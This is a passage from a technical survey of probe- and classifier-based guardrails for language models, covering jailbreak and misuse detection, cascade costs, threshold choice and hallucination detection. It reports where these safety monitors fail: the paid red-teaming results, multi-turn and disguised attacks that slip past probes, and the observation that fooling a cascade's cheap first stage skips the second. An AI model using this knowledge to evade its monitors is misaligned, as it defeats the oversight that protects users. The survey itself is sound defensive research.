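Latent Policy Guard could usually find the rule that applied, citing the right position in a list of policies 91–95% of the time. But when Sadhu and colleagues replaced the violated rule with its permissive counterpart, only 7.1% of the guard's "unsafe" verdicts changed, compared with 44.5% when they removed the rule. The presence of a relevant rule therefore affected the verdict much more than the rule's content did. A correct citation is not enough to show that a guardrail has applied the rule it cites.

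Step-by-step reasoning was the only approach that largely avoided the failure. The same 8-billion-parameter model went from chance to 0.849 when it could reason before answering. That figure comes from 40 sets and one version of the instructions. The reported 74.4% corresponds to 29 of 39 sets, so one set apparently produced no usable verdict. Reasoning also takes far more computation than a probe, and the experiment doesn't show that it is the only solution. Probes trained on the crossed cases performed at chance on the 1-billion-parameter model but reached 0.670 on one with 8 billion, so activations in larger models might contain more of the information needed to answer.

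All 200 sets use a numeric limit, which is a narrow kind of rule. On SafePyramid's pairs with the same conversation and opposite labels, the activation score was exactly at chance. This result gives little reason to expect detectors to do better with rules that forbid a whole subject, although they might.

### Testing again after the monitored model changes

Fine-tuning a model changes its activations, and replacing it with a new model changes what each number in them means. The operator should keep a labelled test set, run it through the updated model, and apply the old probe and threshold before retraining. If AUROC drops, the probe's direction no longer fits the new activations. If AUROC is stable but the false positive rate changes, the scores have shifted and the threshold needs resetting.

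Sadhu and colleagues show that their score can be refitted to a fine-tuned model with few labelled examples. They refitted it to four fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including one for medicine and one for code, using ten labelled pairs for each. AUROC stayed within 0.007 of the original model's 0.962. Because they refitted the score each time, the experiment doesn't show how well the original model's direction would have worked on the fine-tuned versions. They consider guard models to be at a disadvantage because they can't be refitted to the monitored model in this way. But a guard model that processes only text gives the same verdict on a prompt whichever model it protects, so it has less need of refitting for prompts.

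Improving the model won't necessarily improve the probe. In another experiment, fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy at judging compliance from 67% to 93%, but deleting the rule still made no significant difference to the activation score in any of the six domains tested.

Some probes also depend on what the model is about to do. Mishra and colleagues applied Latent Guard at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed tokens that come before the reply. They set the threshold at each position to flag as many harmless requests as the model refused. Of the harmful reworded requests, Latent Guard caught 23% at the end of the request and 44% just before the reply, while the model refused 32%.

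The second version's score largely tracked whether the model was going to refuse, even though it looks like the better detector. In a separate test using only harmful prompts, it scored a refused prompt above an answered one in 90% of pairs. The researchers also counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, which accounted for part of its lead. Of 135 harmful requests that this method counted as answered, only 13 had received harmful help.

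Mishra and colleagues compared different models, not successive versions of one. Still, if an update makes a model more willing to answer some harmful requests, a probe that tracks refusal will probably also give those requests lower scores. The test set should therefore include harmful requests that the updated model answers, and recall on those requests should be reported separately.

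## Detecting jailbreaks and misuse in live traffic

A public chatbot receives one-line questions, prompts of up to a million tokens, conversations that drift between subjects, and repeated attempts to bypass its guardrails. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described probes they had built for such traffic. Anthropic's probe detects requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google's detects requests for help with cyberattacks. In both designs, a language model rechecks a small part of the traffic.

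### Judging the reply together with the prompt

Anthropic's first system of this kind, Constitutional Classifiers, dates from 2025. One language model checked the prompt and another checked the reply. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system required 23% more computation and had a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic.

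Checking the prompt and the reply separately was a weakness because some prompts looked harmless until the model started to reply, and some replies looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. Attacks that exploit this also tend to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Because the two drops differed so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find other attacks that reduce accuracy less.

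They therefore switched to an exchange classifier, a single language model that judges the reply in the context of the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, then the growing exchange in batches of tokens as the model writes. This streaming detection lets the system stop a reply partway through. The change needed no new training method, because the existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

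Anthropic paid red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, up to $35,000 to get past each version. They had to find one strategy that got detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, with each answer scoring at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because it used a larger model to check replies.

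### Training a probe to score a reply in progress

Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the guarded model's own activations to reduce computation. This probe differs from those described earlier in three ways.

The probe takes the activations of all layers at one token as a single long list and learns a weight for each number in it. This removes the need to choose a layer, and accuracy fell when fewer layers were used. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the probe still needs only about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

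It also smooths its scores. During training, the score at each position is the average over the last 16 tokens so that, as with a rolling mean, one stray token isn't enough to raise an alarm. In tests of other window lengths, performance peaked at around 16 tokens. In use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average:

mₜ = a·zₜ + (1 − a)·mₜ₋₁,

where zₜ is the new token's score and a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The system then has to store only one number between tokens, instead of the last 16 scores.

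The third change is to the loss. Each training exchange has one label for the whole text, but the probe has to give a score at every position. Consider two exchanges that open with the same harmless chemistry question, after which one turns to weapons and the other doesn't. An ordinary loss pushes the score for the shared opening towards 50%, because half of the exchanges with that opening have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each position by

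wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ),

where z̄ₜ is the smoothed score at position t and the sum runs over all positions. For smoothed scores of −2, −1 and 3, the weights are 0.007, 0.018 and 0.976. If the exchange is harmful, almost all of the loss comes from the third position, and the probe pays hardly any penalty for treating the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on the one confident false alarm. That suits streaming, where a single alarm cuts off the rest of the reply.

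The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used in training. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, and better than a classifier a third the size of that one. Removing the smoothing or the weighted loss let more attacks through.

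The 1.4% figure may be too low, because an attack counted as stopped if the probe fired at any point, even after the model had written something harmful. The probe also raised more false alarms than the fine-tuned classifiers on harmless scientific requests.

### The cascade and its final score

A cascade screens everything with a detector that uses little compute, then checks whatever looks suspicious with one that uses more. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study from 2025 by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, tried probes as the first stage to detect prompts that asked for help with biological weapons. A probe with an exponential moving average did better than a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the guarded model, but worse than one that used 9%. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest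 classifier tested. The researchers also retrained a copy of the guarded model's last layer as a classifier, which performed about as well as a separate model that used 25% as much compute as the guarded model.

They calculated the cost of a cascade as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2,

where f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the guarded model, the second stage costs as much as the guarded model itself, and 5% of traffic reaches it, the total is 5.1%. In their tests, the best cascades cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some were slightly more accurate than the expensive classifier alone, because the probe had screened out some of its false alarms. But nobody had attacked these systems directly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can reliably fool the first stage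 never has to face the second.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two cascades. In the first, both stages are language models. The first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total. In the final system, a probe replaces the first-stage model, uses almost no compute, and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. This reduces the total to roughly 0.055, about an eighth of the first cascade's.

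For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Both are raw scores, before the sigmoid function turns them into probabilities. The sample values below assume the system escalates an exchange when the probe's score is above −1 and blocks it when the final score is above 0. Anthropic's actual thresholds are probably different.

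| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Final score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request for a soup recipe | −5.0 | Not run | None | Allowed |
| A student's question about how a poison affects nerves | 1.0 | −3.0 | 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.80 | Allowed |
| A disguised weapons request | −0.5 | 4.0 | −0.275 + 1.80 = 1.525 | Blocked |
| A weapons request that misleads the classifier | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.20 | Blocked |

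With a cut-off of 0, the classifier alone would have allowed the last exchange and the probe alone would have allowed the third. Combining them helps only if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on the red-teamers' exchanges, the Haiku-based classifier's scores agreed less closely with the probe's than with those of a second language-model classifier. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two language-model classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison using the test data, which favours the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well.

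### How Anthropic's system held up

The table compares the four designs. Cunningham and colleagues give computing costs relative to their version of the original design.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
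| Two-stage cascade of language models | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in computation. Anthropic estimates that the extra computation is about 1% of what it takes to run the model, which is consistent with 3.5% of the original 23%, or about 0.8%.

The improvement in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that answered all eight questions in enough detail, compared with four such attacks on the original design. But the last row of the table is based on that single vulnerability. If the first and last designs were equally robust and the vulnerabilities were independent, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 found in the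 two designs would be in the last. Anthropic also changed the test between the two designs. It replaced four of the eight questions, paid less for attacks that answered only some of them, and guarded a newer model.

Red-teamers in the bounty programme found no universal attack on the earlier cascade of language models either, but outside experts later found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. That red-teamers found no universal attack in 1,736 hours therefore shows that such attacks are hard to find, but more skilled attackers might still find one. Cunningham and colleagues also report that software bugs sometimes let attacks through, so the operator has to test the whole system as well as the classifiers.

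The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scores real traffic without acting on the results. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so mistaken refusals would affect at most that share of exchanges. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would get a second check and 500 would be refused. The researchers don't say how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful, and nobody knows how many harmful ones the system missed.

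They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025. In their table, however, the original design refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The final system therefore did not reduce refusals sevenfold, but it uses much less compute than its predecessors without refusing much more.

### Very long prompts

In their test on red-teamers' exchanges, Anthropic's researchers cut off conversations at 20,000 tokens. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and Google's first probes failed on prompts of that length. Kramár and colleagues had trained the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code. On these prompts, as noted earlier, dilution made the mean-pooled linear probe miss 99% of attacks.

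Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design removes the dilution by keeping only the highest token score for each of several learned directions and adding those scores. It missed 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts, because any of a million tokens can produce a stray high score. For further experiments, they selected a probe that applies attention within windows of ten tokens. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts.

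The table compares these probes with Gemini models that received a written instruction to detect cyberattack requests. Lower is better in every column.

| Detector | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Automated red-teaming missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
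| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The selected probe solved most of the length problem but still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, in which the conversation gradually becomes malicious. It also missed 42% of the automated red-teaming prompts, in which a language model had disguised a harmful request. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many of each. The probe and Flash both missed 8.6% of short, undisguised attacks.

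The paper's text claims that one variant of the selected probe outperforms every language model, but its results contradict this. The variant's weighted error of 2.50% is better than Flash Lite's but worse than Pro's and Flash's. The results support a weaker claim, that a probe came close to two much larger detectors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Kramár and colleagues also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite and test programs. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at variants of MultiMax on its own. The best had a weighted error of 2.53%, too close to the selected probe's error to say which is better. The search also overfit to noise in the scoring, so its designs improved less on new test data than during the search.

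### Choosing a threshold by weighting the errors

The weighted error in the table is the average of three error rates, weighted by how much each kind of mistake matters to Google. The weights are 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic.

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimise this number on validation data, which contained only short attacks and ordinary short prompts. Suppose a high threshold misses 20% of attacks and flags 0.2% of ordinary prompts, while a lower one misses 10% and flags 1.5%:

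high threshold: (5 × 20 + 50 × 0.2) / 55 = 2.0

low threshold: (5 × 10 + 50 × 1.5) / 55 = 2.3

The high threshold scores better, even though it misses twice as many attacks. The weight of 2 affected only the final test scores, not the choice of thresholds, because the validation data contained no harmless cybersecurity questions.

An operator can convert such weights into the number of false alarms that count as much as one missed attack. With these weights, ten percentage points of missed attacks count as much as one percentage point of false alarms. If 100 of a million exchanges are attacks, one missed attack therefore counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. That may be too many if each alarm ends a conversation and frustrates a user, but 1,000 false alarms do little harm if each only triggers a second check.

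Applying the weights directly to the separate error rates gives 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures don't match the published totals, so the researchers must have combined the rates in some other way. Flash has a lower total error than every probe under either calculation.

### Google's cascade

The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. At that rate it would raise 7,000 false alarms per million such prompts, so it would be a poor choice for blocking requests by itself. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested cascades with two thresholds. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one, while a Gemini model classifies the prompts in between.

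Unlike Google's cascade, Anthropic's never blocks an exchange on the probe's score alone, however high, and it still uses that score after the classifier has run. Google's version skips the second check for the most obvious attacks, but if the probe wrongly gives a harmless exchange a very high score, nothing later can correct the false alarm.

Combining the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lower still when Flash decided about 8% of cases. But the margins of error overlap for most of these comparisons, and the researchers drew the trade-off curves using the test data, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

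### What "deployed" means in each case

The two projects differ in more than their subject.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Model studied | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Text covered | Prompt and reply | Prompt only |
| Main training data | Synthetic exchanges based on a constitution | Expert-labelled prompts, synthetic conversations and user traffic |
| Activations used | All layers | One middle layer |
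| Second stage | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini model with a written instruction |
| Main evidence | Paid human attackers and a month of live traffic | Held-out test sets |

Anthropic's paper describes the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reports how often it would have refused real traffic. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "informed" the probes now used in user-facing versions of Gemini. The probe in their tables may not be the one Gemini uses, and they measured its error rates on test sets. They also say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

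Cyber misuse is probably harder to detect. A request to find a flaw in code may come from the code's owner or from an attacker, and ordinary programming questions resemble both kinds of request. The figures therefore can't show which company built the better probe.

OpenAI has added detectors of this kind more recently. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, it serves two versions of the model, Sol and Terra, with new activation classifiers that cover sensitive domains and can intervene. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of preparing for its next model, adds that these classifiers detect cyber abuse. They work alongside the model's own refusals, other classifiers, and later investigation of suspicious accounts and activity.

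According to OpenAI, Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. That figure covers all the safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much the activation classifiers contribute. Some of the increase may be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards hinder harmless users and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

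### Detecting a harmful reply before the model writes it

Anthropic's classifier can't assess a reply until the model has written it. Diffusion language models might make earlier assessment possible. They start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over several rounds, often many at once, instead of writing from left to right. The model therefore computes activations for the whole reply before it has filled in any words.

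Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, trained one linear probe on the activations of the prompt and another on those of the blank reply. Their detector, ReFuse, takes a weighted average of the two probes' probabilities and refuses the request if that average exceeds a threshold. On LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, nine kinds of attack succeeded 63.3% of the time on average with no defence, 11.3% with the prompt probe alone, and 3.3% with ReFuse.

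The second probe helped most with attacks written specifically for diffusion models. Adding it to the prompt probe cut the success rate of one such attack from 63.4% to 8.6%. The results were weaker on another model, Dream-7B, where one older kind of attack still succeeded 87% of the time. On LLaDA-8B, ReFuse refused less than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions, but refusals of safe prompts with alarming words rose from 12.2% to 15.6%. The most widely used chatbots generate text from left to right, so this method doesn't apply to them directly.

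### Thresholds on real users' prompts

Most academic detectors are never run on live traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how well four detectors based on model internals, a linear probe and three published methods, would perform on it. They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and twelve kinds of published jailbreak.

Each threshold was set to flag 5% of Dolly, a collection of tidy, human-written instructions. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real chatbot users, the linear probe flagged 12–20% of harmless prompts. MTK, a more elaborate method that compares a prompt with stored harmful and harmless examples at each layer, flagged 12–27%. The false positive rate was also too high on WildChat in nearly every case, and removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak barely changed it. Part of the reason is that both methods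 had used Dolly prompts as harmless examples in training, so other Dolly prompts got unusually low scores, which made the thresholds too low.

Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5% but reduced recall. On Vicuna, one of the four models, the linear probe's average recall fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. With a target false positive rate of 1%, no detector based on internals averaged more than 41.6% recall on any model. MTK averaged 17.4% recall on Llama 3, despite an AUROC of 0.962.

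A small change in the threshold can greatly change the share of attacks caught. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of one kind of attack at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. These attacks had very similar scores, just below the first threshold.

Adding examples of the missed attack to MTK's stored set often raised recall for that attack but lowered it for others. On Llama 3, recall for the added attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven kinds fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, recall fell even for the added attack, and the average for the others dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator therefore has to retest the detector on every kind of attack after each update.

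These results don't contradict Anthropic's. The linear probe used one layer of a small, older model and 1,600 training examples, far fewer than a large developer can generate. Tehabsim and colleagues also measured recall on attack prompts, including those that would have produced nothing useful. When they checked 40 replies that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only three contained harmful help that someone could act on. Low recall on prompts therefore overstates how much harm gets through.

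Conversations create another threshold problem because a live system may check the same conversation after every message. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, show this with detectors that use text embeddings from a separate model. One of them, a logistic-regression classifier, flagged 10.7% of harmless requests sent as single prompts. When the same requests were spread over several messages, with the threshold unchanged, it flagged every conversation at least once.

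Their own method, which compares each text with typical harmful and harmless examples, flagged 51% of the harmless conversations when it judged each message separately. When the method also considered the earlier messages, it flagged only 22% and missed slightly fewer harmful conversations. A threshold chosen on single prompts is therefore unsafe for a system that checks repeatedly. The operator should set the threshold by replaying whole conversations and counting how many harmless ones trigger at least one alarm.

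## Detecting hallucinations

A detector that catches one kind of hallucination may miss another completely. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), from Oxford's OATML group, points out that the word "hallucination" now covers almost every way a model can be wrong, and that there is no reason to expect a single mechanism behind all these errors.

### Missing facts, false beliefs and contradicted documents

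A builder should separate at least three cases:

- The model lacks the fact. It has no birth date stored for an obscure footballer, so it makes up a plausible one.
- The model holds a false belief. Its training texts often gave the wrong opening date for a bridge, and it repeats that date every time.
- The answer contradicts a supplied document. A lease requires two months' notice, and the model's summary gives one month.

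Activations are most likely to reveal a hallucination when the model lacks the relevant fact. The model may process an unfamiliar name differently from a familiar one, and it may generate several possible answers, with none much more likely than the others.

A false belief that a model holds confidently may leave no trace in its activations. A model that has learned the wrong opening date for a bridge learned it the same way it learned correct dates, by predicting text that contained it. When someone asks about the bridge, the model recognises the name, retrieves the date and gives it a high probability, as it would a correct date. Activations depend only on the model's training and the prompt, and neither indicates that this date is wrong. The error might still be detectable if the model had also learned the correct date, since the two would then compete. A probe could also learn that myths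 are common on certain subjects, but it would then flag correct answers on those subjects too. Otherwise, detecting a false belief requires an outside source or a second model that doesn't share it.

When an answer contradicts a document, all the evidence is in the text, so a text classifier such as IBM's Granite Guardian can compare the two. Activations might add some information about whether the model drew on the document or on what it learned in training. But a probe for false statements could miss the error in the lease summary, because one month's notice is common and the model may assign it high confidence.

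### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Some of the best evidence that models represent their own lack of knowledge comes from sparse autoencoders. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two sizes of Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels are rough, since a model can correctly guess a fact about a city it has never encountered.

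They then ran the activation of each name's last token through an SAE. They scored each feature by the share of unknown names on which it fired minus the share of known names on which it fired. A feature that fires on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find features that work for all four kinds of name, they ranked features by their lowest score across the kinds. To find features that mark known names, they reversed the subtraction and ranked the features the same way.

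This search found one feature for known names and another for unknown names. The best features were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the "unknown" feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men", while the "known" feature fires on the real names. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features fired more often and the "known" features less often, as expected.

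The features also affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline to answer almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

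Attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens, are part of the explanation. Some heads copy facts about a name to the end of the question, where the model starts its answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. They found a circuit, a group of connected features, that leads the model to say it can't answer. This circuit is active by default, and features for known entities suppress it when a name is familiar. They suggest that many hallucinations occur when these features suppress the circuit by mistake. For example, a model might recognise a scientist's name but not have stored the titles of her papers. The name would switch off the "can't answer" circuit, and the model would invent a title.

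A familiarity feature could therefore catch questions about Wilson Brown but miss invented details about LeBron James. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (2026), a study of four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, also treats familiarity with a name as separate from the reliability of the answer.

A guardrail needs a signal for errors, and Ferrando and colleagues also looked for one. They took activations from just before the answer, left out questions the model had declined, and searched for features that differed between right and wrong answers. In the small chat model Gemma 2B, the best feature had an AUROC of 0.732, which is too low for blocking answers. The feature also activates on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

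### Semantic entropy

If a model lacks a fact, asking the same question again often produces a different answer. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across different meanings. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, according to a separate language model.
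3. Compute H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), where p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on.

Suppose the question is when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the correct answer is 1889.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All mean 1889 | 0 |
| Six mean 1889, three mean 1887, one means 1900 | 0.90 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |
| All mean 1905 | 0 |

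The second row comes from −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90, using natural logarithms.

Grouping by meaning matters because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. If it answers "1889" four times, "In 1889" three times and "It opened in 1889" three times, counting each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.09, even though the year is the same every time.

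The last row of the table shows a confident false belief, and its entropy is as low as that of the correct answer. Sebastian Farquhar, who helped develop the method, acknowledged in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes.

### Probes that predict semantic entropy

Measuring semantic entropy by sampling takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. Kossen, Han and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the model (*Semantic Entropy Probes*, 2024). For each training question, they generated one answer and saved an activation, then sampled ten more answers and computed their entropy. They labelled each question "high" or "low", using the cut-off that made the values within each group as similar as possible. They then trained a logistic regression to predict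 the label from the activation. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a builder could use any collection of suitable questions.

The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did only slightly worse when they used the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of the highest scores came from a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these questions can have only a few meanings, so a probe could do well just by recognising the type of question.

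To check for shortcuts of this kind, Kossen and colleagues added to each question in a trivia test a passage containing the answer. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data contained no such passages. This is evidence that the probe tracks uncertainty. But the probe might also have reacted to the presence of a long passage, and adding irrelevant passages would have tested that.

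Kossen and colleagues tested how well their probes, which predict entropy, find wrong answers. They compared them with accuracy probes, which are trained on answers labelled right or wrong. On familiar kinds of question, the two did about equally well. On new kinds, the entropy probes did better by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC, depending on the model and the length of the answers. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from activations because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. Accuracy probes may also learn which subjects the model is good at, which doesn't help with new subjects.

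Sampling ten answers still found errors more reliably than the probes did. The experiments also covered only short answers. Even those Kossen and colleagues call "long" were single sentences of about 100 characters.

### Finding invented names in long answers

A long answer may contain dozens of facts, so a single score for the whole text isn't very useful. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it, to detect invented entities such as names, dates and citations. An entity occupies a specific run of tokens, so the probe can flag it immediately, while a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

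Obeso and colleagues had five open models answer questions that called for many specific details, including requests for biographies and summaries of court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for them, and labelled each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted every entity not labelled "supported" as hallucinated.

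Each label applies to a whole entity, though often only part of it is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the last digits. Training therefore starts with an ordinary loss on each token and gradually shifts to a loss on the highest score within each entity. This second loss requires only one high-scoring token in an invented entity, but low scores on every token in a real one.

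They tried a plain linear probe near the end of the model and a version with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The probes were not trained on HealthBench (medical questions) or MATH (mathematics problems).

| Test set | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Linear probe (AUROC) | LoRA probe (AUROC) | LoRA recall at a 10% false positive rate |
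|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 72% |
| HealthBench, long answers | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 71% |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 95% |
| MATH | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 65% |

Unlike the linear probe, the adapters change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues limited this by penalising differences between the original model's predictions and the adapted model's. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version with a strong penalty kept an AUROC of 0.890 on LongFact while barely changing the model's output.

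Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones.

A 10% false positive rate is high for a tool that highlights suspect details. If an answer contained 50 entities, five of them invented, the probe at 72% recall would flag an average of 3.6 invented entities and 4.5 real ones, so more than half of the highlights would be wrong.

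Some of those errors may come from incorrect labels. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. In another check, the researchers inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The same process labelled both the training and the test data for long answers, so the scores partly measure how well the probe reproduces Claude's mistakes.

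The method also isn't designed for errors that combine real entities wrongly, such as "Marie Curie discovered penicillin", which contains no invented name. The probe may still detect some of these errors, because Claude sometimes labelled a longer phrase when it couldn't attribute an error to a single entity.

Probes trained on one model also worked on answers written by other models, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of their performance on their own model's answers. Much of the signal must therefore be available to a model that only reads the answer. None of the four baselines was a text classifier trained on the same labels, so it is unclear how much information the activations add beyond the text. The result suggests that running an answer through a larger model that has learned the correct fact could catch some false beliefs. Probes on larger models did best regardless of which model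 wrote the answer, but using a second model requires a full pass through it.

Obeso and colleagues also tried using the probe as a guardrail. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. When the system stopped an answer as soon as any token scored too high on the probe, accuracy on the remaining questions improved. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the probes aren't reliable enough for production.

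*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes miss nonlinear patterns, and describes small neural networks that might do better at scoring each token. However, when Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) replaced their linear probes with a small neural network in *Detection Without Correction*, AUROC rose by only about 1%.

### Probes compared with the model's own confidence

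A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so an operator can measure its confidence without training a probe. Roy and colleagues compared this method with probes on seven open models, using 500 trivia questions. Their confidence score combines the probabilities of the answer's tokens and adjusts for length.

| Model | Parameters | Best probe (AUROC) | Confidence (AUROC) | Probe before the answer starts (AUROC) |
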